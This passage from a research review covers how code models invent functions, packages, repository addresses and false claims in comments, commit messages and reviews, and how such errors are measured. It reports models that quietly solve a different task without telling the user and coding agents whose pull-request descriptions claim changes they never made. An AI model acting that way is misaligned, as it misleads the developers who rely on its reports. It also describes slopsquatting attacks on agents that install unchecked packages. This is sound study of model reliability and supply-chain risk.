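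Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, report these pass rates as percentages, with the arrows showing the effect of the documentation.

| Model | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.2 → 44.8 | 26.1 → 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3 → 51.5 | 52.9 → 53.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9 → 56.2 | 52.4 → 56.7 |

On ndonnx, the documentation removed only 33% to 37% of the failures, whereas a correct argument list prevented three-quarters of invalid cloud calls. The two experiments used different models and different measures. A cloud call was valid if its name and arguments matched the API, but an ndonnx task needs more than four functions on average and the whole solution must work. Gains were smaller on numba-cuda, partly because many tasks gave strong hints that let larger models rely on general knowledge of graphics programming.

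In one failed ndonnx solution, the model called an invented function, `ndx.average`. The task was to smooth a series of numbers, and the prompt described the library's array class and `maximum` function. Python did not report the missing function because the program had already stopped at an earlier line, which used `len` on an array that does not support it. The model also could not tell from the prompt that `average` was missing, because the prompt described only the functions in the reference solution.

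In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete documentation of ndonnx, which covers 179 functions, and asked it to write 200 practice tasks with solutions. Of these, 46% had obvious errors when run. The researchers attribute many of the errors to functions that do not exist or to wrong uses of real ones, but do not give separate figures. Models can therefore still invent names when a long prompt includes the full list of functions, but it is unclear how often.

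Most of the other published examples involve misuse of real functions. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the model passed unconverted input to `multiply`, although the documentation stated that the function needs at least one ndonnx array. In another, the model called `where` with one argument instead of three. Li and colleagues describe a task in which each row of a table had to reach a given mean. The model used `sum` to calculate the mean. The code ran and would pass a check for invented names, but the result was wrong.

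Practice with a library seems to reduce such errors. Li and colleagues built MemCoder, a system that runs each solution and saves information for later tasks, including working examples, notes on misused functions and warnings about nonexistent names. GLM-4-Plus passed 33.1% of the ndonnx tasks with an ordinary document search and 69.2% when MemCoder was added. It passed 56.2% when given all the right documentation but no memory.

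Some of this gain could come from copying solutions to similar tasks, because MemCoder stores those too. In a version with a simpler search, removing the stored tasks lowered GLM-4-Plus's pass rate on ndonnx by 5 points, while removing the notes on individual functions lowered it by 11. The system also had test results for earlier tasks, which a developer starting work on an unfamiliar codebase might not have.

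## Sampling studies of invented packages and repositories

Invented packages are easier to count than invented methods because package names are public. A program can look up a name in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, without running the code or knowing anything about the project. This has allowed researchers to sample invented package names on a much larger scale than invented functions or parameters. Most of these studies follow the same steps:

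1. Collect thousands of programming questions.
2. Have each model answer every question, usually once and without tools.
3. Extract the package names from the answers.
4. Look up each name in the registry and count the names that are missing.

The third step is the hardest because a module, which is a unit of code inside a package, can have a different name from its package. For example, the line `import yaml` loads a module from the package PyYAML. No general rule converts one name into the other, and two packages can contain modules with the same name. A researcher who treats every imported name as a package name will therefore count some correct code as invented.

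### Models of 2023 and 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this kind. It appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but the models it tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so its rates of invented packages are now mainly a historical baseline.

About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow. For the rest, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming requests. There were 19,200 prompts each for Python and JavaScript. Sixteen models answered the Python prompts and 14 of them also answered the JavaScript ones, which gave 576,000 answers.

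Spracklen and colleagues collected package names from install commands rather than import statements, but install commands appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original question. Most of the names they counted therefore came from answers to these two questions, and the model may not have used all of them in its code.

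The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate of invention was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, but the commercial group had only three GPT models from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates (3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript), and CodeLlama 7B had the highest (26.12% and 35.71%).

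Unfamiliar subjects seem to have increased the rate of invented packages. Half of the prompts concerned questions or packages that were popular in 2023, and the other half concerned older ones. All 16 models invented Python packages more often for the recent subjects, by about 10% on average.

Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each, to see whether the same names recurred. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. If every name had been an unlikely random choice, hardly any would have recurred in all ten runs.

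The temperature setting may explain some of the repetition. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for lists of packages at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give almost the same answer each time. If they kept this setting for the repeated runs, many names would recur for that reason alone. Even so, a name that recurs at a low temperature is one to which the model assigns a high probability, like `get_user` in the invented example about lookup functions, so choosing the most probable answer would not remove it.

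Most of the distinct invented names (81%) came from only one of the models tested. Nearly half of the invented Python names (48.6%) were at least six single-character changes away from the closest real package, so they were not usually near-misses. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real npm packages, so the models had named a package for the wrong language.

Models could often recognise their own inventions. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether each name in a mix of real and invented ones was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess even when they have some information about whether the guess is right.

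Further training on answers that contained only real packages reduced DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's rate of invented package mentions from 16.1% to 2.7%. But it also reduced the model's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### Five models from 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov reports the share of package mentions that are invented (the mention-level rate) and the share of all answers that contain at least one invented package (the generation-level rate). The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the generation-level rate excluding refusals, which include empty answers and replies of "none".

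| Model | Mentions invented (%) | Answers with an invented package (%) | Refusals (%) | Answers with an invented package, excluding refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 | 3.1 |

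GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response. It refused almost a third of the prompts, and a refusal cannot contain an invented package. Excluding refusals raises its rate per response from 2.15% to 2.15 / (1 − 0.3151) ≈ 3.1%, which moves it from the lowest rate to the third highest. This adjustment is imperfect because the prompts it refused may have differed from those it answered. Churilov also ran the model at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both rates.

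#### Corrections to earlier versions

These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave mention-level rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models had invented. News reports still repeat those numbers, but Churilov has withdrawn them.

In the earlier versions, Churilov checked names against lists of packages that were older than the answers, so a package registered after the list was made but before the model answered counted as invented. For the new version, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registries, using two methods and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the package existed, its creation date showed whether it had been registered before the model named it.

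The largest correction concerned import statements. Earlier versions counted names like `yaml` as invented packages even when the code was correct. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

- 189 were correct imports of real packages.
- 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model answered.
- 44 were names that no registry would accept.
- 11 were uncertain, and 1 was a variant spelling of a real package.

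The rates of all five models fell by about a fifth. The list of shared names shrank to 104, mainly because 26 of the earlier names had appeared only in correct import statements. The figure of 127 was wrong, because the old method gives 139 names on the stored data.

Churilov's counts probably still contain some errors. Churilov matched modules with packages using a table of about 1,157 common import names, so correct imports of less common packages can still count as invented. Four of the 104 shared names belong to the web framework Ember, which provides modules under those names inside its main package, so an answer that only imports them may be correct.

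#### Comparison with the older models

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as reliable as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison uses GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 3.59%, which covers only Python. With JavaScript mentions included, GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 3.76%, slightly above Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.63%.

However, Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements in the answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. The two rates therefore measure different things, and their similarity is weak evidence that models have not improved. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so contamination may have lowered the newer models' rates.

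Whether the gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed also depends on which models one compares. The open models in the older study had at most a few tens of billions of parameters, while DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion. Small open models still invented many packages in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to list useful packages for 4,000 tasks in four languages. Depending on the model, 16.1% to 47.9% of the listed packages did not exist.

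The newer models Churilov tested invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues found. Invented packages made up 4.38% to 5.95% of mentions in Python and 1.67% to 2.93% in JavaScript. The difference remained after Churilov removed the known import names, but any rarer import names left in the data would inflate only the Python rate.

All five models still invented names more often for subjects that were popular in 2023 than for older ones, both on Stack Overflow questions and on requests based on package descriptions. Across the models, the rate rose from 2.28% to 3.10% of mentions for the questions and from 4.79% to 5.44% for the requests. The models were released between October 2025 and March 2026, so their training data probably included the 2023 subjects. Those subjects may have been rarer in the data, which would fit the theory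 that models guess when facts are rare in their training data.

#### Names that all five models invent

Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 88 were supposed Python packages and 16 were supposed npm packages. These 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Most invented names are therefore rare, while a small group recurs often and in models from different companies. Names in this group are the most useful for slopsquatting, which means registering a package under a name that models tend to invent.

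Just over half of the shared names (54) are one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that some come from tutorials and posts that use an informal name for a package and end up in several companies' training data. Others may arise when models extend a naming convention too far. The study did not examine training data, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How counting rules change the rate

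Churilov's correction for import names is one of several that can change a rate substantially. A registry also omits modules that come with a language, such as Python's `os` and `math`, because nobody needs to install them. When Djire and colleagues treated these modules as invented, the average rate for Python rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. The increase reached 9.4 points for one of the remedies they tested, in which the model reviews its own list.

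They argue that earlier studies overstated the problem for this reason, but the size of the error depends on the method. Churilov found no built-in modules among the names that earlier versions of that study had counted as invented.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, extracted 48,494 references to crates (Rust packages) from code by six models, including GPT-5, and counted 22.2% of them as invented. The rates ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. These are several times Churilov's rates, although the models are of similar strength.

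Much of the difference comes from what counts as a crate. About 45% of the supposed inventions were real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that the code referred to as if they were separate crates. The most common was `thread`, with 1,086 occurrences. A reference such as `thread::spawn` fails to compile if the program has not imported the module, but the module is not invented. If the 45% applies evenly to the six models, about 12% of their crate references were to names that did not exist.

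Even that figure may be too high. Five of the ten most common "invented crates" were `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. Each is the name of a real Rust type with a `t` in front. The extraction program would produce such names if it read the `t` in `\t`, the code for a tab character, as part of the next word. That seems more likely than several models making the same strange mistake hundreds of times.

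An extraction error could also explain why the rate barely differed between models. Zheng and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the rates were all between 18.8% and 21.6%. They suggest that the models had seen too little Rust for size to help. But when Djire and colleagues asked two other Qwen models for lists of Rust crates, the rate was 63.1% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 33.7% for the one with 3 billion.

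### Requests that name something nonexistent

In the studies above, the model introduces the invented name. In Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, the user does. A developer might misremember a package's name or copy it from an unreliable source, and a good assistant should point out the mistake. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and put them to 17 open-weight models. The requests cover six programming languages and fall into three groups:

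- Impossible tasks ask for something that a theorem or the request itself rules out, such as counting the exact number of different items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. Some ask for algorithms that do not exist.
- Plausible nonexistent entities include packages, library functions and compiler settings that sound real but are not.
- The last group contains misspelled package names, packages from the wrong language and altered versions of classic problems, along with some open tasks that mention no false name.

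They also wrote 91 solvable controls by slightly changing these requests, such as by replacing a nonexistent package with a real one. A model that refused every request would do badly on the controls.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using a note that explained why each request could not be met. An answer that gave a warning but still included the code counted as a hallucination. The judge's labels matched human labels for 94% of 138 sampled answers.

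The models hallucinated on 54% of the unsatisfiable requests and refused 31%. They handled the other 15% soundly in other ways, such as by writing code that corrected a misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 23%, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, at 90%. Only one of the 1,547 answers to the solvable controls was a refusal, so the models were not generally too cautious.

#### What larger models learn

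Larger models recognised impossible tasks much more often than smaller ones, but their advantage in recognising nonexistent packages and features was smaller. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages.

| Model size in parameters | Models | Impossible tasks | Plausible nonexistent entities | Nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
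| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32 | 61 | 85 |

DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model, hallucinated on all 22 requests that named a nonexistent npm package or Rust crate. When asked for one that would load settings from a file, it gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

This pattern makes sense if models learn mainly from what people write. Textbooks and papers explain that certain problems have no solution, so a larger model can learn more of these results. But hardly anyone writes that a particular package does not exist. A model must infer that the package is not real from having learned nothing about it, and it would have learned almost as little about a rare package that does exist.

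The effect of size is uncertain, however. All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and most of the larger ones are newer. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that may have made them less accurate. Gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B are a better comparison because they belong to the same family. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. On plausible nonexistent entities, the hallucination rate was 80% for the larger model and 79% for the smaller.

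MiniMax-M3 is an exception, with a hallucination rate of 31% on plausible nonexistent entities. On 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight solvable controls, it used its whole output limit on reasoning and never answered. Dasu and colleagues counted the empty answers to unsatisfiable requests as hallucinations, which raised the model's overall rate by about five percentage points.

#### Misspelled and fictional names

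The models accepted a misspelled package name in only 14% of cases, but accepted a fictional npm package in 94%. A model can catch a misspelling by recognising the well-known package name it resembles, but a fictional name that follows the usual conventions has no such counterpart.

The contrast is smaller for other languages. The models accepted 87% of fictional Rust crates, 63% of fictional Python modules and 33% of fictional Java interfaces. Dasu and colleagues do not break down the rate for misspelled names by language. If most of the misspelled names were Python packages, the fair comparison would be between 14% for misspelled names and 63% for fictional ones.

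#### The effect of wording

Each request had one of ten openings. Those that presented the task as routine work, such as writing an example for internal documentation, had the highest hallucination rate (64%). Requests from someone learning the language had the lowest (43%). The rate for the documentation opening was 21 points higher than for the two openings that sounded like personal questions, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34.

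Dasu and colleagues gave each request only one opening, so different openings went with different tasks. The order of the openings stayed the same after they adjusted for request type, but measuring the effect of the opening properly would require giving every request each of the ten openings.

Djire and colleagues used a more forceful instruction, telling models to install and use packages that earlier models had invented. For Mistral 7B, the most reliable of their eight models on ordinary prompts, the average share of invented packages rose by 47.8 points, to about 64% of the packages it named. Many of these mentions would have repeated a name from the prompt, so the increase measures how readily the model accepts a false name rather than how often it makes one up.

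#### Quietly solving a different task

In 13% of the hallucinations, the model solved a different task from the one requested and didn't tell the user. It might drop a constraint or give the standard solution to a problem that the user had changed. The judge agreed with human labels on this kind of detail in only 67% of cases, so the 13% figure is approximate.

This behaviour is hard to detect because in 88% of these cases the code would compile and run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false. Similarly, in 18% of the hallucinations about plausible nonexistent entities, such as packages, the model wrote ordinary code with real components and attached the fictional name to it. Looking up the code's packages in a registry would not reveal this mistake.

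### Addresses of recent repositories

Code models also have to supply names when a developer asks for a repository. The developer might tell a coding agent to "clone" (download a copy of) a project and give only the project's name. The project's GitHub address also contains the name of the account that owns it, which often can't be worked out from the project's name.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested how often models get a project's repository address wrong. They chose ten projects created in 2025 that had become popular on GitHub and five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a download command for each project 100 times, without tools.

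Models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of cases for the recent projects and in 0.9% for the old ones. Error rates for the recent projects ranged from 72.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for the two Gemini models. According to Spira and colleagues, models gave the right address only for projects older than their training cut-off.

This is some of the clearest evidence in the literature that unfamiliarity leads to wrong names, since the task was the same for old and recent projects. However, the projects also differed in popularity. Each of the old ones had more than 180,000 GitHub stars, and the recent ones had far fewer. Models might make errors on a recent project because they have seen it only a few times, even if it is in the training data.

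In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the address named an owner account that did not exist. Other answers named a real account that had no such repository, or gave an address that led to a different project. Models often used the project's name as the owner's name, a sensible guess that was usually wrong.

#### What web search changes

The researchers repeated the test in Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web. They asked each of six models to clone every project 20 times. Four of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) searched in 59% to 99% of runs, and only 1.5% to 8% of their addresses for recent projects were wrong.

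The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a search tool but did not always use it. Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no errors in the 155 runs that produced an address. Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs, and 71.5% of its addresses were wrong. The wrong addresses were exactly the ones it gave without searching.

Whether a model searched depended partly on the prompt's wording. In a test with one recent project, the Gemini and GPT models searched in 94% to 100% of runs when told to "clone" it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked for a command to clone the project, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT in none.

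Across all the tests of wording, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the model had searched, but only 4 of 442 were correct when it had not. Spira and colleagues did not assign which runs would search, so other differences between the runs could have contributed. But already knowing the answer was evidently not why the models skipped the search.

### Why these rates cannot be compared directly

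The rates from these studies range from about 2% to 100%, largely because the researchers set different tasks and counted different things. The table gives the range across models or groups of models.

| Study | Task | What the rate measures | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Write code and list packages | Invented package mentions | 5.2 (commercial), 21.7 (open) |
| Churilov | Write code | Invented package mentions | 3.63–5.02 |
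| Churilov | Write code | Answers with an invented package | 2.15–3.39 |
| Djire and colleagues | List packages | Invented package mentions | 16.1–47.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Write Rust code | Crate references counted as invented | 16.2–26.9 |
| Dasu and colleagues | Meet an unsatisfiable request | Answers with a hallucination | 23–90 |
| Spira and colleagues | Find a recent project without tools | Wrong addresses | 72.3–100 |

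The choice of unit alone can change the measured rate of invented packages several-fold. Suppose a model gives ten answers. One lists 20 packages, half of them invented, and each of the other nine lists one real package. Of the 29 package mentions, 10 are invented (34%), but only one of the ten answers contains an invented package (10%). Averaging the invented share of each answer gives 5%.

The same effect appears in real data. Across the Rust prompts, 63.1% of the packages that Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) listed did not exist, but the average share per prompt was 39.8%. Prompts that led to long lists also tended to produce more invented names.

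The choice of prompts matters just as much. In Churilov's study, requests based on package descriptions produced about twice as many invented mentions as Stack Overflow questions, with the same models and counting rules. Dasu and colleagues chose requests that should mislead a model, and Spira and colleagues chose projects too new for most models to know. None of these samples represents developers' everyday requests, so none of the rates gives the chance that a developer's next request will produce an invented name.

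Most of the tests also gave the models no tools, and none of the package studies measured how often coding agents look up a package before using it or notice a failed install command. The results for repository addresses suggest that agents could prevent most such errors by looking up names first. An agent that installs packages without checking could still install one that someone has registered under an invented name.

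## Annotated comments, commit messages and reviews

Code models also write prose about code, including comments, documentation, commit messages (developers' notes on saved changes) and reviews of other people's changes. Gao and colleagues point out that a machine has to parse and run code, whereas people read prose. An invented name in a comment doesn't affect how the program runs, so it can stay there until a developer looks for the thing it names.

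In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) report that GPT-3 described the Java method `getOptions` as returning all the options added with `addOption`, a method that the relevant classes did not have. In 43% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues found, the code could run and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false.

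### Early commit messages

Before large language models, researchers trained neural networks to turn a diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, into a commit message. One such network, by Jiang and colleagues, scored 31.92 BLEU on 3,000 changes to popular Java projects. *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) investigated why it scored so well.

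About 16% of the messages in the data contained almost no information. One bot had written 12.8% of the test messages, each consisting of "ignore update" and a file name. Another 3.2% were trivial, such as "update changelog". Liu, Xia and colleagues removed both kinds and retrained the network. They also wrote a simple program that finds the most similar diff in the training data and copies its message.

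| Method | BLEU, all messages | BLEU, without bot and trivial messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 31.92 | 14.19 |
| Copying from the most similar change | 38.55 | 16.42 |

The drop is too large to be explained by the number of removed messages alone. Even if the network had scored 100 on those 16% and 14.19 on the rest, a simple average would be only about 28. BLEU instead pools word sequences from the whole test set, so long messages count for more, and the bot's messages contained long file paths.

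The copying program beat the network on both datasets and took 30 seconds or less, while the network needed at least a day of training. Six doctoral students also compared the two methods on 200 changes from the cleaned data. They rated 27.8% of the copied messages and 27.4% of the network's messages as close in meaning to the developer's own.

The network seems to have done something close to copying. In a separate sample of 200 of its messages from the original data, 71 were good, and for 70 of these the training data contained a nearly identical message attached to a similar diff. *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs* (2019) reproduced the network's results, found that performance fell sharply when the data was cleaned more strictly, and concluded that such models do well by memorising certain constructions. Comment generators of the period may also have benefited from memorisation,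 since Nie and colleagues found that researchers mostly tested them on projects that also supplied training data.

### Generic text from newer models

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, trained three models to write commit messages and review comments, and labelled 1,596 of the outputs. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are general language models from 2024. The third, CCT5, is an older and much smaller model built for code changes. They labelled an output "uninformative" if it did not contradict the code but was too vague to be useful, such as "Minor refactoring in VRaptor".

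| Model | Uninformative commit messages (%) | Uninformative reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCT5 | 15.7 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 3.8 |

The low figures for reviews by the two general models do not mean that these reviews were specific, because annotators used the label only if the text had no other fault. For example, they classified "This is a temporary fix", which could apply to thousands of changes, as a hallucination because it describes the change instead of reviewing it.

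Coding agents write descriptions for their pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by five agents and labelled 974 of them by hand. In 432 of these, the description did not fully match the change. The most common fault was describing a change that the agent had not made (45.4%). Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text.

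These percentages are shares of the faulty descriptions, and Gong and colleagues chose many of the 974 because an automatic score had flagged them. That score, s, is a weighted average of three signals:

s = 0.3 · s_scope + 0.4 · s_files + 0.3 · s_task

The score is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. Descriptions that scored below 0.61 counted as seriously inconsistent, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell into this group. In a labelled sample of 600, the score found only 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and 26% of those it flagged were not misaligned. It also cannot detect a false statement about a function if the description mentions the right types of file.

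Developers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, but much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot. It wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and developers merged only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the descriptions may have announced work that the agent never finished.

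Generic text has therefore outlasted the early generators, but neither study shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 write it.

### How often the text is wrong

Three groups of researchers, including Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, labelled generated text by comparing it with the code. Kang and colleagues examined comments that three models each wrote for 180 Java methods. Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, examined longer summaries of Java methods by seven open models, including Llama 3 70B. All the models in these studies are now old or small, so the rates they report are mainly a baseline.

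| Study | Type of text | Outputs labelled | Outputs with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Comments | 540 | About 20 (GPT-4), 33 (GPT-3), 50 (StarCoder) |
| Maharaj and colleagues | Summaries | 411 | 31.6 |
| Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam | Commit messages | 804 | 14.2–21.6 |
| Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam | Reviews | 792 | 42.8–47.0 |

The unit of measurement affects these rates, as it does for invented packages. Maharaj and colleagues labelled 9,933 pairs, each consisting of a name in a summary and the sentences that mention it. Among the pairs whose sentences were relevant, 3.2% of the descriptions were wrong. But almost a third of the summaries counted as hallucinated, because one wrongly described name was enough.

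Studies also differ in what they count. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam counted reviews that contradicted themselves, copied the input or did not review anything. The text conflicted with the code in 24% to 27% of reviews and 13% to 20% of commit messages. In one such review, CCT5 suggested replacing `orderPathKey` with `orderPath`, although `orderPathKey` did not appear in the change.

Annotators could not judge the correctness of 22% to 43% of the reviews, often because a review mentioned a function or default value that the diff did not show. Some of those names may have been invented and others may have existed elsewhere in the project, so the study cannot give a rate for invented names.

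Agreement between annotators was also higher for summaries than for changes. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Maharaj and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 on 4,354 pairs that two sets of annotators labelled independently. In the study of code changes, kappa in the second pilot round was 0.56 for reviews and 0.38 for commit messages. It rose above 0.95 only after the two annotators discussed their disagreements.

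In the comments that Kang and colleagues examined, GPT-3 more often misdescribed the code it was given, or guessed wrongly about other methods that the code called, than it invented names. Maharaj and colleagues attribute about half of the hallucinations in the summaries they studied to complex code and 13% to misleading names.

### Checking the names, then the claims

Maharaj and colleagues designed a checker that follows the names in a summary back to the code:

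1. A parser lists the identifiers in the code.
2. A language model lists the code names mentioned in the summary, and a filter removes any that the summary does not contain.
3. A program looks for each name in the code and flags those it cannot find.
4. For each name it finds, a language model reads the sentences that mention it and judges whether they are true of the code.

One of their examples shows why the last step is necessary. A Java method called `getJobID` takes an argument called `jobName` and only returns −1. IBM's Granite-20B model described it as fetching the job's ID from a database. A shortened summary might read "`getJobID` uses `jobName` to retrieve the job's ID from the database." The lookup finds both names, so the sentence passes step 3. But the method never uses `jobName` or contacts a database, so the sentence is false and should fail step 4.

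The model apparently guessed what the method does from its name. Its description would be right for many other projects, as would the guess that an unknown lookup function is called `get_user`.

Maharaj and colleagues compared this procedure with giving a model the code and the summary and asking it to find errors. Each score below is the average of the F1 for hallucinated summaries and the F1 for sound ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

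| Checking model | Asked directly | With names traced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.41 |

On this dataset, a checker that flagged every summary would score 0.24, and one that flagged none would score 0.41. Tracing names therefore made GPT-4o a useful checker, but Mistral 7B did no better than a checker that flagged none. GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.61, when judging individual names.

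The lookup can miss a reference to the class `PreparedStatement` if the summary calls it a "prepared statement". It also flags names that are absent from the method but may exist elsewhere in the project. Between 8.7% and 19.6% of the code names in the seven models' summaries had no match, but not all of these were invented.

Searching the whole repository avoids some of these false alarms. In *DocAgent*, Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025) extracted the project-owned names from generated documentation and measured what share existed anywhere in the repository. When GPT-4o mini was given only the code it had to document, 61.1% of the names existed. The share was 95.7% with DocAgent, a system that can search the repository and documents each function after those it depends on.

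The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the published counts do not match the percentages. The counts for DocAgent are 265 existing names out of 305, or 87%. The counts for GPT-4o mini alone are impossible, with more existing names (366) than extracted ones (347).

A name check also cannot penalise a comment that mentions no names. "Processes the input and returns the result" contains nothing to look up, so a model could pass the check by being vague. The check also misses false claims that contain no project-owned names. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives the example of a review that warned of an SQL injection, an attack through database queries, although the change was unrelated to SQL.

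To check comments' claims about behaviour, Kang and colleagues had a language model write tests from each comment, then ran the tests on the code. In one case, GPT-3 wrote a comment saying that a method throws a `MathException` if its parameter `a` is not positive. The code actually returns `NaN` ("not a number"), so a test that expects the exception would fail. Accurate comments led to significantly more passing tests than comments that misdescribed behaviour. This approach works less well for claims about a developer's intentions, and a test may fail because the test itself is wrong.

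*Remember Your Trace* (2026) checks repository documentation sentence by sentence and reports two scores. Consistency is the share of checkable claims that the code supports, and relevance is the share of the text that is on topic and can be checked. Separate scores make it harder for vague text to pass as accurate. However, a true and relevant sentence can still contain little that is specific to the project.

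### Why BLEU misses both faults

As Dong, Lou and colleagues noted in *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (2023), researchers still judged commit-message generators by aggregate scores such as BLEU, which takes no account of the code. The usual formula is

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the developer's text, and B is a penalty for text that is too short.

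Suppose a developer wrote "Returns null if no account matches the given email". A model writes "Returns null if an account matches the given email", which is false. The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the developer's comment are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6. The brevity penalty B is 1 because the comments are the same length, so the BLEU score is about 60. Another model writes "Gives back nothing when the email is unknown", which is true. It scores zero because it shares only two words with the developer's comment and no sequence of two or more words.

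BLEU can also reward generic text. If the developer wrote "update changelog", a model that generates the same message gets a perfect score, even though the message doesn't describe what changed.

Kang and colleagues found no significant relationship between BLEU and accuracy in 141 comments written by GPT-3. They found none for eight other methods either, including asking GPT-3 whether the comment matched the code. In the study by Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, CCT5 had both the highest BLEU score on reviews and the highest hallucination rate, though the differences in BLEU were small.

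However, BLEU gives some indication of whether text is hallucinated. In that study, sound text had a higher BLEU score than hallucinated text about 65% of the time for commit messages and 55% for reviews, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this advantage comes from the labelling rules, because annotators automatically accepted any text that meant the same as the developer's.

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam also combined BLEU with other signals, such as the model's confidence and how much each part of the input influenced the output. The combination ranked a hallucinated text above a sound one 75% of the time for commit messages and 69% for reviews. Its accuracy on reviews was 82.7%, but about 81% of the reviews in this test were hallucinated, so flagging every review would have been about 81% accurate.

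### A test for generic text

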